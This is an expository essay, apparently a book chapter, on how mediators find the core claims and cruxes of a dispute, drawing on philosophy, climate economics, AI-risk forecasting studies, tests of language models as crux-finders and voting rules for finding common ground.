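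When the parties have nothing left to say, they may have had no real dispute, or they may have reached their most basic disagreement. A mediator can't tell which from the method alone. Chalmers suggests asking what depends on the answer. Nothing depends on whether the man went round the squirrel, for example, which suggests that dispute was only about words.

People can also claim too early that they have reached bedrock. Chalmers thinks this claim is rarely justified. If two people disagree only about whether an object is a car and agree on everything else about it, their dispute is verbal. His candidates for bedrock are a few very basic words, such as "ought", "conscious" and "exist". The shopkeeper's "should" may not be bedrock here. If he says a 10% loss is too much because it would put him out of business, he has made another factual claim, which his accounts can support or refute.

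Chalmers's idea of a bedrock dispute is the most exact account available of what a core is, but a core is more provisional. A bedrock dispute doesn't rest on any more basic dispute, whereas a mediator knows only that nobody has found a more basic one yet. Chalmers also admits that he can't refute opponents who think disputes are all connected and none is more basic than the others. On their view, people could always keep splitting the question from a different starting point.

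Bedrock also leaves out plain conflicts of interest. The residents and the shops may agree on everything about the car park, including what would be fair, and still each want the other to pay. The method then has no disputed sentence to work on. Stevenson's disagreement in attitude covers this case, so a mediator looking for the core of the dispute also needs his test.

### Disagreements too deep for argument

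In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Robert Fogelin (2005) doubts that stating hidden premises does any good. He starts with an easy argument about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last on a shopping trip. The two people can argue because they both know the roads and neither wants bad fish or melted ice cream. They also share procedures, as baseball fans do when they accept the record book. Fogelin calls such an exchange normal. When people lack this background, he says, they cannot really argue, even if they keep using words like "prove".

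A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, comes from a clash between framework propositions, the principles that people normally argue from rather than about. His main example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair to individuals, because many who benefit never suffered from prejudice and many who lose out never gained from it. Supporters reply that people suffered prejudice as members of a group, so one group has a claim against another. Both sides could accept all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims at all, and Fogelin could see no way to settle that question.

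He thinks that stating the framework propositions and discussing them directly, as decomposition does, fails because each proposition belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living. The claim that a fertilised egg is a person, for example, may rest on a belief in the soul, and that belief on a tradition based on revelation and faith. Further splitting produces more claims that the other side rejects, until, he says, only persuasion is left. But he doesn't think such disagreements are common, and a heated dispute need not be a deep one. The high street dispute isn't deep by his standard, since both sides would accept a count of the takings.

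The first reply was Lugg's (1986) *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, disagreed with Lugg and held that some disagreements defy rational resolution, but he also disagreed with Fogelin, arguing that such a disagreement can rest on a single proposition rather than a whole system. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejected Fogelin's thesis and argued that people can rationally resolve even disagreements about fundamental principles. According to Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, people have read Fogelin in two ways, and Feldman answers only the reading on which framework principles are by nature beyond argument. On the other reading, the parties have too little in common to argue from.

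Davson-Galle's reply matters most for mediators. If the conflict rests on one proposition, they can isolate it in an argument map and report it accurately in a flag. But a one-line flag makes the conflict look much smaller than it is when a whole system is in dispute. Fogelin's own examples support both possibilities, since he states the quota dispute in a sentence but the abortion dispute keeps expanding.

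Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could know that their disagreement is deep. If they can't, they have good reason to keep splitting the question before they give up on argument. If they do give up, they may still be able to agree on a procedure. Stevenson notes that a union and a company that cannot agree on wages may both prefer arbitration to a stalemate.

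### Words that describe and judge at once

All this assumes that people can separate facts from values. The philosopher Hilary Putnam is the best-known critic of that assumption, and his favourite examples are words like "cruel". Someone who calls a teacher cruel describes how the teacher behaves and condemns it at the same time. It is hard to split this into a fact and a value judgement, because the factual part tends to depend on values too. "The teacher makes pupils suffer" doesn't capture cruelty, since dentists also make people suffer and they aren't cruel. "The teacher makes pupils suffer needlessly" may come closer, but somebody then has to judge which suffering is needed.

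A mediator can reply that a rough sorting is enough, since it only has to help decide what to do next about each sub-claim. This works for "traffic makes the high street dangerous". If the parties can't use the word "dangerous", they may agree that cars injured four people last year and disagree about whether that is too many. "Dangerous" combined a description with a judgment, and the parties could separate the two because they agreed about which facts mattered.

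"Keeping hens in cages is cruel" is harder to classify. A farmer and a campaigner might agree that the hens are healthy and can't spread their wings. The farmer says the hens aren't suffering, because they aren't in pain. The campaigner says a hen that can't behave naturally is suffering, whether or not it is in pain. A vet could measure pain, but the campaigner would say this measures the wrong thing. They disagree partly about a fact and partly about what should count as harm, and banning the word "suffering" may not separate the two.

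The reply holds for many claims but not all, so a mediator needs a third category for mixed ones. It is safer to treat these as possible parts of the core than as questions for research, which may never answer them. The objection also matters less if the mediator sorts people's answers rather than their words. Stevenson thought the difference between believing and wanting was "beyond any practical objection". If a chess expert opens weakly against a novice, onlookers may not know whether he thinks the move is strong or is being kind, but they understand that these are different explanations. Likewise, the mediator doesn't need to decide what "cruel" means before asking the farmer whether he would give up the cages if he learned that the hens were in pain.

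### How people and language models sort disputes

Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, studied how people see these differences from the outside. They distinguish causal codes, which are beliefs about what leads to what, from moral codes, which are views about what is desirable. "Moral" is broad here and includes a preference for profit. In their illustration, a company considers opening a daycare centre. Its staff may disagree about whether the centre would relieve employees who have children, which is a causal difference. They may also disagree about whether such relief would make the company more inclusive or would be unfair to employees without children, which is a moral one. (A mediator might want to ban "inclusive" before accepting this diagnosis.)

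In two experiments, participants read short descriptions of conflicts. In the first, they could tell causal differences between the parties from moral ones. In the second, when the parties differed in either way, participants saw more personal friction and negative feeling, expected more avoidance, and thought a resolution less likely. These effects were stronger for moral differences, and strongest when the parties differed in both ways. Participants were judging other people's conflicts, so the results show which conflicts look hard to resolve, but these may not be the ones that are harder to resolve in practice.

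Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, then repeated the first experiment with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models distinguished causal from moral codes much as people do. But when the parties to a conversation differed morally, both models rated causal disagreement higher and moral disagreement lower than human participants did. This tendency was especially strong in GPT-4 when the questions used concrete language about the issue, as a mediator's questions normally would. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 and the human participants on both rating scales.

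Both models are long out of date, so current systems may not make this mistake, but it is worth testing for. More recent tests of models as mediators measure other skills. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) had models judge and steer heated online arguments, and found closed models such as GPT and Claude better at both tasks than open ones. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), which covers conflicts between cultures, models stepped in at the right moment less than 33% of the time.

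Developers have built tools that depend on this kind of sorting. PEEL, by Koçak, Puranam and Nghi Truong, uses several language models to extract an argument's premises and sort them into definitions, causal claims, evaluations, facts and forecasts. They tried it on podcast interviews with AI experts. Koçak told Emory Business that the dispute over whether AI threatens human existence came down mainly to causal assumptions about how AI systems behave. That may well be right, but a model with GPT-4's bias would also tend to give that answer, so having people label a sample of the same premises would be a useful check.

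*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares interpretations of the same argument under six political worldviews, from libertarian to communist. A language model sorts the differences into value conflicts, definition differences, assumption gaps and priority differences. These categories don't quite match what a mediator needs. Assumption gaps can be empirical or normative, so the label covers both missing facts and clashes of values. Definition differences can also hide a conflict. The tool's profiles define freedom as the absence of coercion for libertarians and as the capability to flourish for social democrats. If the two sides used Chalmers's labels for these two senses, they might agree that a tax-funded basic income reduces freedom₁ and increases freedom₂, but they would still disagree about which a government ought to protect.

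In a study by Stieger and colleagues, 52 participants from academic settings rated the analysis of these differences 4.07 out of 5 for ease of understanding. The researchers left testing its correctness to future work. A clear but wrong explanation is a particular risk here because readers have little reason to question it.

In the high street dispute, such an error makes the core look bridgeable. The resident and the shopkeeper talk about the losses they expect, 2% and 20%, but may never mention the losses they would accept, 15% and 5%. A model that considers only what they say will classify the dispute as causal and suggest a trial. Both sides agree because each expects the figures to prove them right, and "the town should run a trial" goes on the list of shared claims. Readers of the list will expect the results to end the dispute, especially if they share the view of Koçak and colleagues'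 participants that causal conflicts are easier to resolve. The trial then shows a loss of 10%. Both sides accept the figure, but the resident still wants the closure and the shopkeeper, who has lost a tenth of a month's takings, still opposes it. The mediator could have learned before the trial that a 10% loss would not settle the dispute by asking both of them what loss they would accept.

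## Finding the claims that carry the disagreement

A crux is a sub-claim on which the sides differ and whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion. The residents and the shopkeepers may disagree about many claims, most of which the town could settle without anyone changing sides. For example, a shopkeeper may think the new bollards are ugly while a resident likes them. If the shopkeeper would oppose the closure with any bollards and the resident would support it with any, their disagreement about the bollards is not a crux, and a mediator would waste an evening discussing it.

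### Double crux

In the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, Sabien's *Double Crux* describes a way for two people to look for cruxes together. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a double crux, which is a second statement, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A.

They start by making the disagreement specific, preferably as a question about what to do in a particular case. Each then lists what would change his or her own mind, and they compare lists. When they find a candidate for B, they imagine it settled each way and check whether they would change their minds. Often B turns out to rest on something else, and they repeat the process. The goal is for both to accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. For example, both might accept that schools should have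 uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't.

The procedure depends on good faith. Someone who wants to win has a reason to hide the crux, perhaps in a long list of supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time on the others. Even honest people can be wrong about their own cruxes. Sabien warns that you may check B, the supposed crux, and find that your belief in A hasn't changed. He also says the technique has "yet to receive formal study".

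The high street dispute shows how two people can lack a double crux. The shopkeeper would accept a loss of up to 5% of takings, and the resident up to 15%. Whether the loss will exceed 5% is therefore a crux for him, and whether it will exceed 15% is a crux for her, but no single threshold is sure to be a crux for both. They can still agree that the street should close if the loss is 5% or less and stay open if it is above 15%.

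### Claims that divide people without explaining why they differ

A mediator can't hold all these conversations when hundreds of people are involved. Picking out the claims that separate the two camps most cleanly is an unreliable substitute, because opposed groups differ about many things that have little to do with their quarrel.

In *Understanding Tax Policy*, for example, Stantcheva (2020) surveyed representative samples of Americans about income and estate taxes. In her model, the policy a person wants depends mainly on how they think taxes affect the economy (efficiency), who they think gains and loses, and what they consider fair. Democrats and Republicans differed at every step of this reasoning, so a search for divisive claims would have found many about efficiency, such as whether high taxes make people work less. But support for the taxes was associated mainly with people's views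 on fairness, government and the benefits of redistribution. Stantcheva traced the partisan gap to these views too, not to beliefs about efficiency.

Correlations like these can't establish causation, so she also ran experiments. Teaching people about redistribution raised their support for more progressive taxes, while teaching them about efficiency had no effect. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the lesson would also have had no effect if people didn't believe it. Settling the efficiency question would probably bring the parties little closer. The rest of the dispute is about facts as well as values, though, because the benefits of redistribution are partly a matter of fact.

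Software can make the same mistake when it looks for cruxes. Talk to the City (T3C) uses language models to sort many people's statements into topics and claims. Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that adds a crux step, which the company tried on up to ten essays about the future of AI. For each topic, the model receives every claim with its speaker's name and has to write a new statement that "would best split the participants into two groups", assign people to each side, and explain its reasoning.

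The prompt doesn't cover whether anyone would change their mind if the statement were false. A claim that half the residents and half the shopkeepers accept splits the town evenly, but it can't explain why one group wants the closure and the other doesn't. The statement that best separates the two camps may just restate the conclusion. One of the prototype's most divisive statements was that the benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks, which is nearly the whole debate.

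The tool then compares the cruxes in pairs, using a "controversy matrix". Each speaker adds 0 to a pair's score if they agree with both statements or disagree with both, 1 if they agree with one and disagree with the other, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown. High scores are supposed to mark the pairs on which opinions diverge most. But the matrix can rank a pair nobody has discussed above one on which people's opinions differ. If ten people have said nothing about a pair, it scores 5, while a pair on which all ten have given their views and four agree with only one of the statements scores 4. A pair can also score high because one statement is roughly the negation of the other, in which case everyone agrees with one and disagrees with the other, and the second statement adds nothing.

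The prototype also made a more basic error, before the model looked for cruxes. It recorded the AI researcher Katja Grace as believing that work on AI capabilities is crucial for learning how to make AI safe, and so placed her on the side that disagreed with one crux. That sentence appears in her essay, but in a list of other people's opinions that she was addressing. Weights & Biases found the mistake by tracing the claim back to its source, and noted that the tool has to learn to recognize when writers are quoting views they don't hold. For a mediator, this error is worse than a clumsy crux, because careful writers quote their opponents more than careless ones do and so are more likely to be placed on the wrong side.

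### The exchange test

To find out whether a premise explains a disagreement, one can give one side the other's premise, leave everything else alone, and measure how much of the gap closes. This is the exchange test. Suppose each side's conclusion is a number that depends on two premises, $x$ and $y$, through the same function $f$. If side B takes over side A's $x$ and keeps its own $y$, the share of the gap that closes is

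$$\frac{f(x_A, y_B) - f(x_B, y_B)}{f(x_A, y_A) - f(x_B, y_B)}.$$

Exchanging $x$ alone removes almost all of the disagreement if the share is near 1, and almost none of it if the share is near 0. This test is hard to run in one's head, but economists whose conflicting answers come from computer models can run it exactly.

In 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review*, in which the economist Nicholas Stern and his team called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Earlier economic models had mostly recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, compared the two approaches by the price of emitting a ton of carbon. This was 311 dollars in the Review and 17.12 dollars for 2005 in DICE, the model Nordhaus had developed at Yale.

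Nordhaus attributed the disagreement to the discount rate. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains that if money earns 3% interest, £103 next year is worth £100 today, and economists convert all future costs this way. Over a century, the choice of rate makes a large difference. At the 1.4% that Stern preferred, £100 of damage a hundred years from now counts as about £25 today, while at 5% it counts as 76p.

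The rate itself has parts. In the standard formula, with a stable population,

$$r = \rho + \alpha g.$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate on money and $g$ is the yearly growth in what each person consumes. The time discount rate $\rho$ measures how much less people's welfare counts simply because they live later, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. Stern set $\rho$ at 0.1% because he thought that only the chance of human extinction justified counting later generations for less. With $\alpha = 1$ and growth of 1.3%, $r$ is 1.4%. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that a newspaper article had confused the two rates, implying that a near-zero $\rho$ meant a near-zero discount rate on money.

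Nordhaus then put Stern's time discount rate into DICE, in two different ways:

| | Time discount rate ($\rho$) | $\alpha$ | Carbon price, dollars per ton | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE as it was | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | 17.12 | |
| DICE with Stern's $\rho$ | 0.1% | 1 | 159 | 48% |
| DICE with Stern's $\rho$, and $\alpha$ refitted | 0.1% | 2.25 | 19.55 | under 1% |
| *Stern Review* | 0.1% | 1 | 311 | |

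The first exchange closes about half the gap in dollars, or about three-quarters on a logarithmic scale, since it multiplies the price by nine and the whole gap is a factor of eighteen. Either way, the time discount rate looks like a major crux. Nordhaus couldn't say what explained the rest because the Review had used a different model, but he noted that the Review's damage estimates were also much higher than usual.

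The second exchange resolves almost none of the disagreement. Nordhaus argued that nobody can choose $\rho$ and $\alpha$ separately if the model has to match the interest rates and savings that economists observe. If $\rho$ goes down, $\alpha$ has to go up. Later generations then count equally, but they will also be much richer, so an extra pound matters less to them and the discount rate on money stays high.

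So the same ethical premise explains half the dispute or hardly any of it, depending on what else stays fixed. This is more than a technical nuisance, since it uncovers a second crux: whether a judgement about what people owe to later generations has to fit the way people save and invest now. Nordhaus thought it should, partly because he found the alternative absurd. On the Review's assumptions, he calculated, it would be worth paying 7 trillion dollars today to prevent a loss of 0.01% of output that began in 2200. Someone who thinks that markets are no guide to ethics can accept all his arithmetic and still side with Stern. (Two economists can also settle on the same discount rate for different reasons, so a shared number doesn't prove that they share the premises.)

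The list of premises can also be incomplete, and an exchange test can measure only the premises that someone has thought to include. For example, Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, used DICE to examine changes in relative prices, arguing that the things nature provides will become more expensive as other goods become more plentiful.

### Why the order matters

Stern's side held that its conclusion depended on both a serious view of the risks and an ethical concern for later generations. According to a reply quoted in an encyclopedia article on the *Stern Review*, "Jettison either one and you will have a much reduced programme for action". When premises combine in this way, the share of the disagreement that each one explains depends on which one is changed first.

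Suppose closing the high street will pay off if and only if more people come on foot and those people spend enough to make up for the lost drivers. The resident gives each claim a probability of 0.9, the second on the assumption that the first is true, so the resident's probability that the closure pays off is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The shopkeeper gives each 0.3 on the same basis, which gives 0.09, a gap of 0.72.

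If the shopkeeper adopts the resident's view of how many people will come, his estimate rises to $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, which narrows the gap by 0.18. If he then adopts her view of their spending as well, his estimate rises to 0.81, which closes the remaining 0.54. In the reverse order, spending closes 0.18 and the number of visitors closes 0.54. Each premise therefore accounts for a quarter of the dispute or three-quarters of it, depending only on which one he adopts first.

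The two premises together account for the whole gap between the estimates, but a mediator who tests them one at a time will miss this. Giving the shopkeeper either one of the resident's premises closes 0.18 of the gap, and the two changes add up to 0.36, which is only half of it. The mediator could easily attribute the other half to stubbornness or a clash of values. The direction of the test also matters, because giving the resident one of the shopkeeper's premises cuts her estimate from 0.81 to 0.27, a change of 0.54. The mediator can average the two orders to get 0.36 for each premise, but it is more honest to report both figures and to test the premises together as well as separately.

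The exchange test can also miss part of a disagreement, as it does in the dispute over takings. If the shopkeeper accepts the resident's forecast of a 2% loss, he supports the closure. If he keeps his own forecast of 20% and adopts her 15% limit, he still opposes it. The test therefore attributes the whole dispute to the forecasts, yet the two still disagreed after the trial showed a 10% loss. The test assumes that one side's belief is right, and here both were wrong, so it is worth repeating with a figure between the two forecasts.

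### How much the best cruxes would settle

Disputes without a shared computer model are harder to test. The most careful attempt concerns whether AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 experts in the field who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the worried experts spent a median of 31.

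The two groups' estimates barely converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the discussion, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well.

The participants also proposed cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. For each one they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think about the risk; the researchers worked out what a "no" would imply. Three of the questions show how differently a claim can behave:

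| Question, by 2030 | Chance of "yes": worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US government require testing of AI systems before release? | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Will most people who have studied the matter accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment? | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
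| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |

(All figures are medians. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) The testing question divides the groups more sharply than almost any other, but the answer wouldn't change either group's median estimate. The alignment question matters a great deal to the worried group, but both groups expect the same answer. Only the third question is a full crux, and it was the best one by the study's measure. The researchers expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

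The study calls a question like this a convergent crux because people expect to disagree less once they know the answer. They expect the answer to a divergent crux to leave them further apart. The strongest divergent crux was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates, which would reassure the worried group but leave the median sceptic unmoved. The two groups' most informative questions had nothing in common except a tendency to follow people like themselves. Sabien's procedure needs one statement that could move both sides, and after eight weeks these groups had found only weak ones.

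Small numbers are to be expected mathematically, because if people expected an answer to move their estimates in one direction on average, they would have moved them already. One participant, whom the study calls Yael, put the risk at 22.9%. She gave the third question a 31.5% chance of a "yes", which would raise her estimate to 30.5%, while a "no" would lower it to 19.4%. Weighted by her own odds, those two estimates average 22.9%, which is where she started. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* therefore says that no single question is likely to close a large gap.

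Giving Yael her opponent's odds comes closer to an exchange test. Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, thought a "yes" had only a 15% chance. With that figure, Yael's estimate averages 21.1%, which closes about 8% of the gap between them. The institute said it was exploring a measure of this kind, called "counterpart credences".

These results don't show that facts explain only 5% or 8% of the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened at once, and premises that have little effect alone can have a large effect together. They also had to use questions with answers by 2030 to explain a disagreement about 2100. When they asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, the median estimates were 40% and 30%. That suggests much of the disagreement is about timing, but they changed the time span and the set of disasters together,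 so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The groups were small, and the ranking of most questions could be due to chance. Later events haven't shown which kind of forecaster to trust, either. In a follow-up to an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and that both underestimated AI progress.

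### Asking a language model for the cruxes

A language model that could name the cruxes before anyone met would save a great deal of work. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler version, in which a model has to predict only disagreements among its own forecasts. The researchers had models forecast the same event many times, with separate reasoning in each run. A model then compared the runs in pairs and picked out the factual questions on which their reasoning differed. Separately, the researchers asked the models to list the cruxes in advance.

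The events were 59 American college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model listed free throws as a possible crux. Its forecasts actually differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To score the lists, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped paraphrases, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the cruxes between the lists at random and recalculated the share. For basketball, the real lists overlapped in 13.4% of groups and the shuffled ones in 39.2%. For Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

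The shuffle deals out a pool that already contains the right answers, so both lists get some of them. A score below the shuffle therefore means that the two lists cover different subjects, not that the model would have done better by guessing. Asking for more specific predictions shrank the gap by about a third but didn't improve the overlap itself, so vague wording was only part of the problem. Reading a single finished forecast came much closer to the shuffle, but it still missed most of the cruxes that the full basketball comparison found.

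The test used small models, and the one that named cruxes for the Metaculus questions hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts used. Every crux also counted equally, so nobody knows whether the missed ones would have changed a forecast. The study therefore measures which claims the runs disagree on, but not which of those claims explain their different conclusions. CruxBench, another 2026 test, comes closer to measuring that, because it scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits on CruxBench, against 0.007 for a baseline that picks a time at random.

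These results are little more than a warning for disputes between people. Repeated runs of one model differ by chance and by what they happen to read, whereas residents and shopkeepers differ in what they stand to lose, which they may know very well. A model might predict people's cruxes better or worse than its own, but neither study tested this. People aren't reliable at predicting cruxes either. Of the 33 short-term cruxes proposed by Rosenberg and colleagues' participants, six would not have moved the median person in either group, including the much-discussed question of whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030.

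A mediator can still start the conversation with a model's list, provided that the residents and shopkeepers can add to it. The mediator gets better evidence by asking each side to suppose that the other is right, first about one premise at a time and then about several together.

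## Testing which claims every side accepts

Which claims every side accepts depends partly on how the mediator counts the votes. Suppose the council puts two claims from the high street dispute to a wider vote, in which 70% of the voters are residents and 30% are shopkeepers:

| | Residents who approve | Shopkeepers who approve | Overall approval | Lowest group approval | Product of group approvals |
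|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 10% | 0.095 |
| Claim B | 70% | 65% | 68.5% | 65% | 0.455 |

Overall approval weights each group by its size, so claim A gets $0.7 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 10 = 69.5\%$. It beats claim B by one point, although nine in ten shopkeepers reject A. The other two measures ignore group size, and B wins by a wide margin on both.

Scoring a claim by its lowest group approval fits the definition of a bridging claim, because a score above 50% means that most members of every group approve. But the score depends entirely on the group that approves least, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) points out. A claim with approvals of 95% and 65% scores no better than one with 65% and 65%. The paper proposes a more flexible formula, with one setting for how much extra weight to give groups with lower approval and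 another for how much a group's size counts.

Polis uses the product. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the aim is to prevent a tyranny of the majority, since even one small group can keep a claim's score low if it is united against it. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees as

$$\frac{\text{agree votes} + 1}{\text{all votes} + 2},$$

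and multiplies the estimates. The added numbers stop a few early votes from counting for too much. A group that hasn't voted gets 1/2, and a group with three votes, all in favour, gets 4/5 rather than certainty.

*Community by Design* (2025) says that the product of the groups' approval rates captures a crucial goal but is "largely ad hoc". The product can rank a claim that most of one group rejects above a claim that most of both groups accept. For example, approvals of 90% and 40% score 0.36, while 55% and 55% score 0.30. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. Approval of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so mediators shouldn't compare scores from consultations with different numbers of groups.

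### Who counts as a side

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the mediator sorts the voters by age instead of trade, and the shopkeepers are spread evenly between young and old. Claim A then has 69.5% approval in both groups and counts as a bridging claim, although the shopkeepers still reject it.

Polis groups people who vote alike instead of asking which side they are on, but The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one right way to form the groups. Asking people their side would mean collecting sensitive information and relying on its accuracy.

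Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, studied how well short lists of opinions represent the people who voted on them. They used American discussions about the right to protest, with up to about 300 participants per question, and grouped people by political leaning. On divisive questions, a list of the most popular opinions did no better than a random list at giving each person at least one opinion they approved of. Popular opinions tend to resemble each other, so a second one often adds few new supporters. Ranking each opinion by its approval in the group that liked it least did better. For very short lists, the best methods were designed to represent every sufficiently large group with a shared opinion, including groups nobody had labelled beforehand.

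### A veto in proportion to size

A mediator who has to choose one wording from many drafts can get a similar guarantee. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The method requires rankings rather than approvals.

Suppose there are ten drafts. A coalition of 30% of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer the same eight drafts to it. A coalition of 70% needs only four. In general, a coalition $T$ out of $n$ voters blocks draft $a$ if there is a set of drafts $S$ that every member prefers to $a$, and

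$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the share of all drafts that are in $S$. If a language model can write endless drafts, $\mu(S)$ is the probability that the next one is in $S$. The proportional veto core is the set of drafts that no coalition can block. A minority of any size can therefore keep out roughly its own share of the drafts if its members agree on which ones are worst. Nobody has to identify the minority in advance.

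One way to find such a draft is to start with one more draft than there are voters and have each voter in turn strike out the remaining draft they like least. The last draft left is in the core. To see why, suppose the members of a coalition all prefer every draft in some set to the last draft. None of them struck out a draft from that set, because the last draft was always available to strike out instead. Each struck out a different draft outside the set, so the set is too small for them to block the last draft.

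When the number of possible drafts is unlimited, the core can be empty, because there may always be a better draft. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a small allowance $\epsilon$ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which makes blocking harder. The smallest allowance that a draft needs to escape every block measures how far it falls short of common ground. The number of drafts and voters that the method has to sample doesn't depend on the size of the population. But the proof requires a large sample, about 10,800 drafts for an allowance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success.

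The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to choose among drafts. Chooi and colleagues criticise this method because even a slim majority can override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method picks the insult because it beats every other statement head to head. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of the voters that prefers all 99 neutral statements can block the insult.

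The number of copies of a statement doesn't affect the Schulze method's result, as long as every voter treats them as interchangeable. This lets the insult win here, but it also stops anyone from winning by adding exact copies. The veto core counts drafts, so whoever controls the model that writes them can change how much a minority can block. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters have to accept the source of the drafts. The guarantee is also weak when there are few drafts. If claims A and B were the only options and most voters preferred A, the majority could block B, but the 30% could not block A. A mediator should therefore use the veto core to choose among many wordings, and use group approvals to find which claims both sides accept.

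Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on six topics. For each topic, they used a language model to simulate 100 Americans, write a statement for each person, and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule was given only 20 voters and 20 statements, and the team scored its choice against all 100. On abortion, the average allowance needed was 0.0008 for a veto procedure, 0.0075 for Borda (which gives points for each place in a ranking), 0.0108 for Schulze, and 0.0865 for plurality (which counts only first choices). Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics.

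The test favours the veto procedure because it measures what that procedure is designed to achieve. Schulze's score also means that the strongest objectors exceeded the blocking threshold by only about one percentage point on average. The case for the veto core therefore depends more on the worst-case outcomes it rules out than on typical results.

The difference was larger when the team had a model write a compromise itself. With mixed voters, its statements on abortion did well, needing an allowance of 0.0055 when the model had seen the 20 statements. With only conservative voters, they needed 0.2313, worse than a random choice (0.1751), apparently because the model wrote for an average public rather than for the people voting. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered the allowance to 0.1065, while the veto procedure needed 0.0013.

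### The peacebuilder dialogues

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding use of lowest group approval so far, which took place during a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. More than 100 peacebuilders took part in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. The organisers treated the third group as a separate side because its members might not fully identify with either of the others.

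Each of the three groups first held its own dialogue to build trust, and then all three held a joint one. In each dialogue, participants answered open questions on an online platform called Remesh and voted on some of each other's answers, and software estimated their votes on the rest. The team selected answers with high approval in every group and added others chosen by the algorithm behind Community Notes on X, which estimates how much support a statement has after allowing for its slant. A GPT-4 model condensed these answers into a few statements, which native speakers and representatives of each side reviewed. Finally, the participants voted on every statement, so no votes were estimated.

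About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue, which produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Approval in the group that least supported each item ranged from 90% to 94% for the demands and from 84% to 96% for the messages.

Participants also ranked the statements, and one demand ranked well above others with similar approval. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" had 92% approval in the group that favoured it least, about the same as the other demands. Statements received one point for a first place, half a point for a second and so on, averaged over the groups. The ceasefire statement scored 0.88, and none of the other demands scored above 0.33.

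These figures show that this kind of process can find agreement under great strain, but they don't show what Israelis and Palestinians in general would accept. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, there was no comparison group, and the team published only some of the results.

### Approval for claims that commit nobody

Konya and colleagues also warn that their method, because it rewards approval, will tend to favour statements too bland to use in, say, a peace agreement. It is usually easier to get both sides to approve an abstract or harmless statement than a concrete one.

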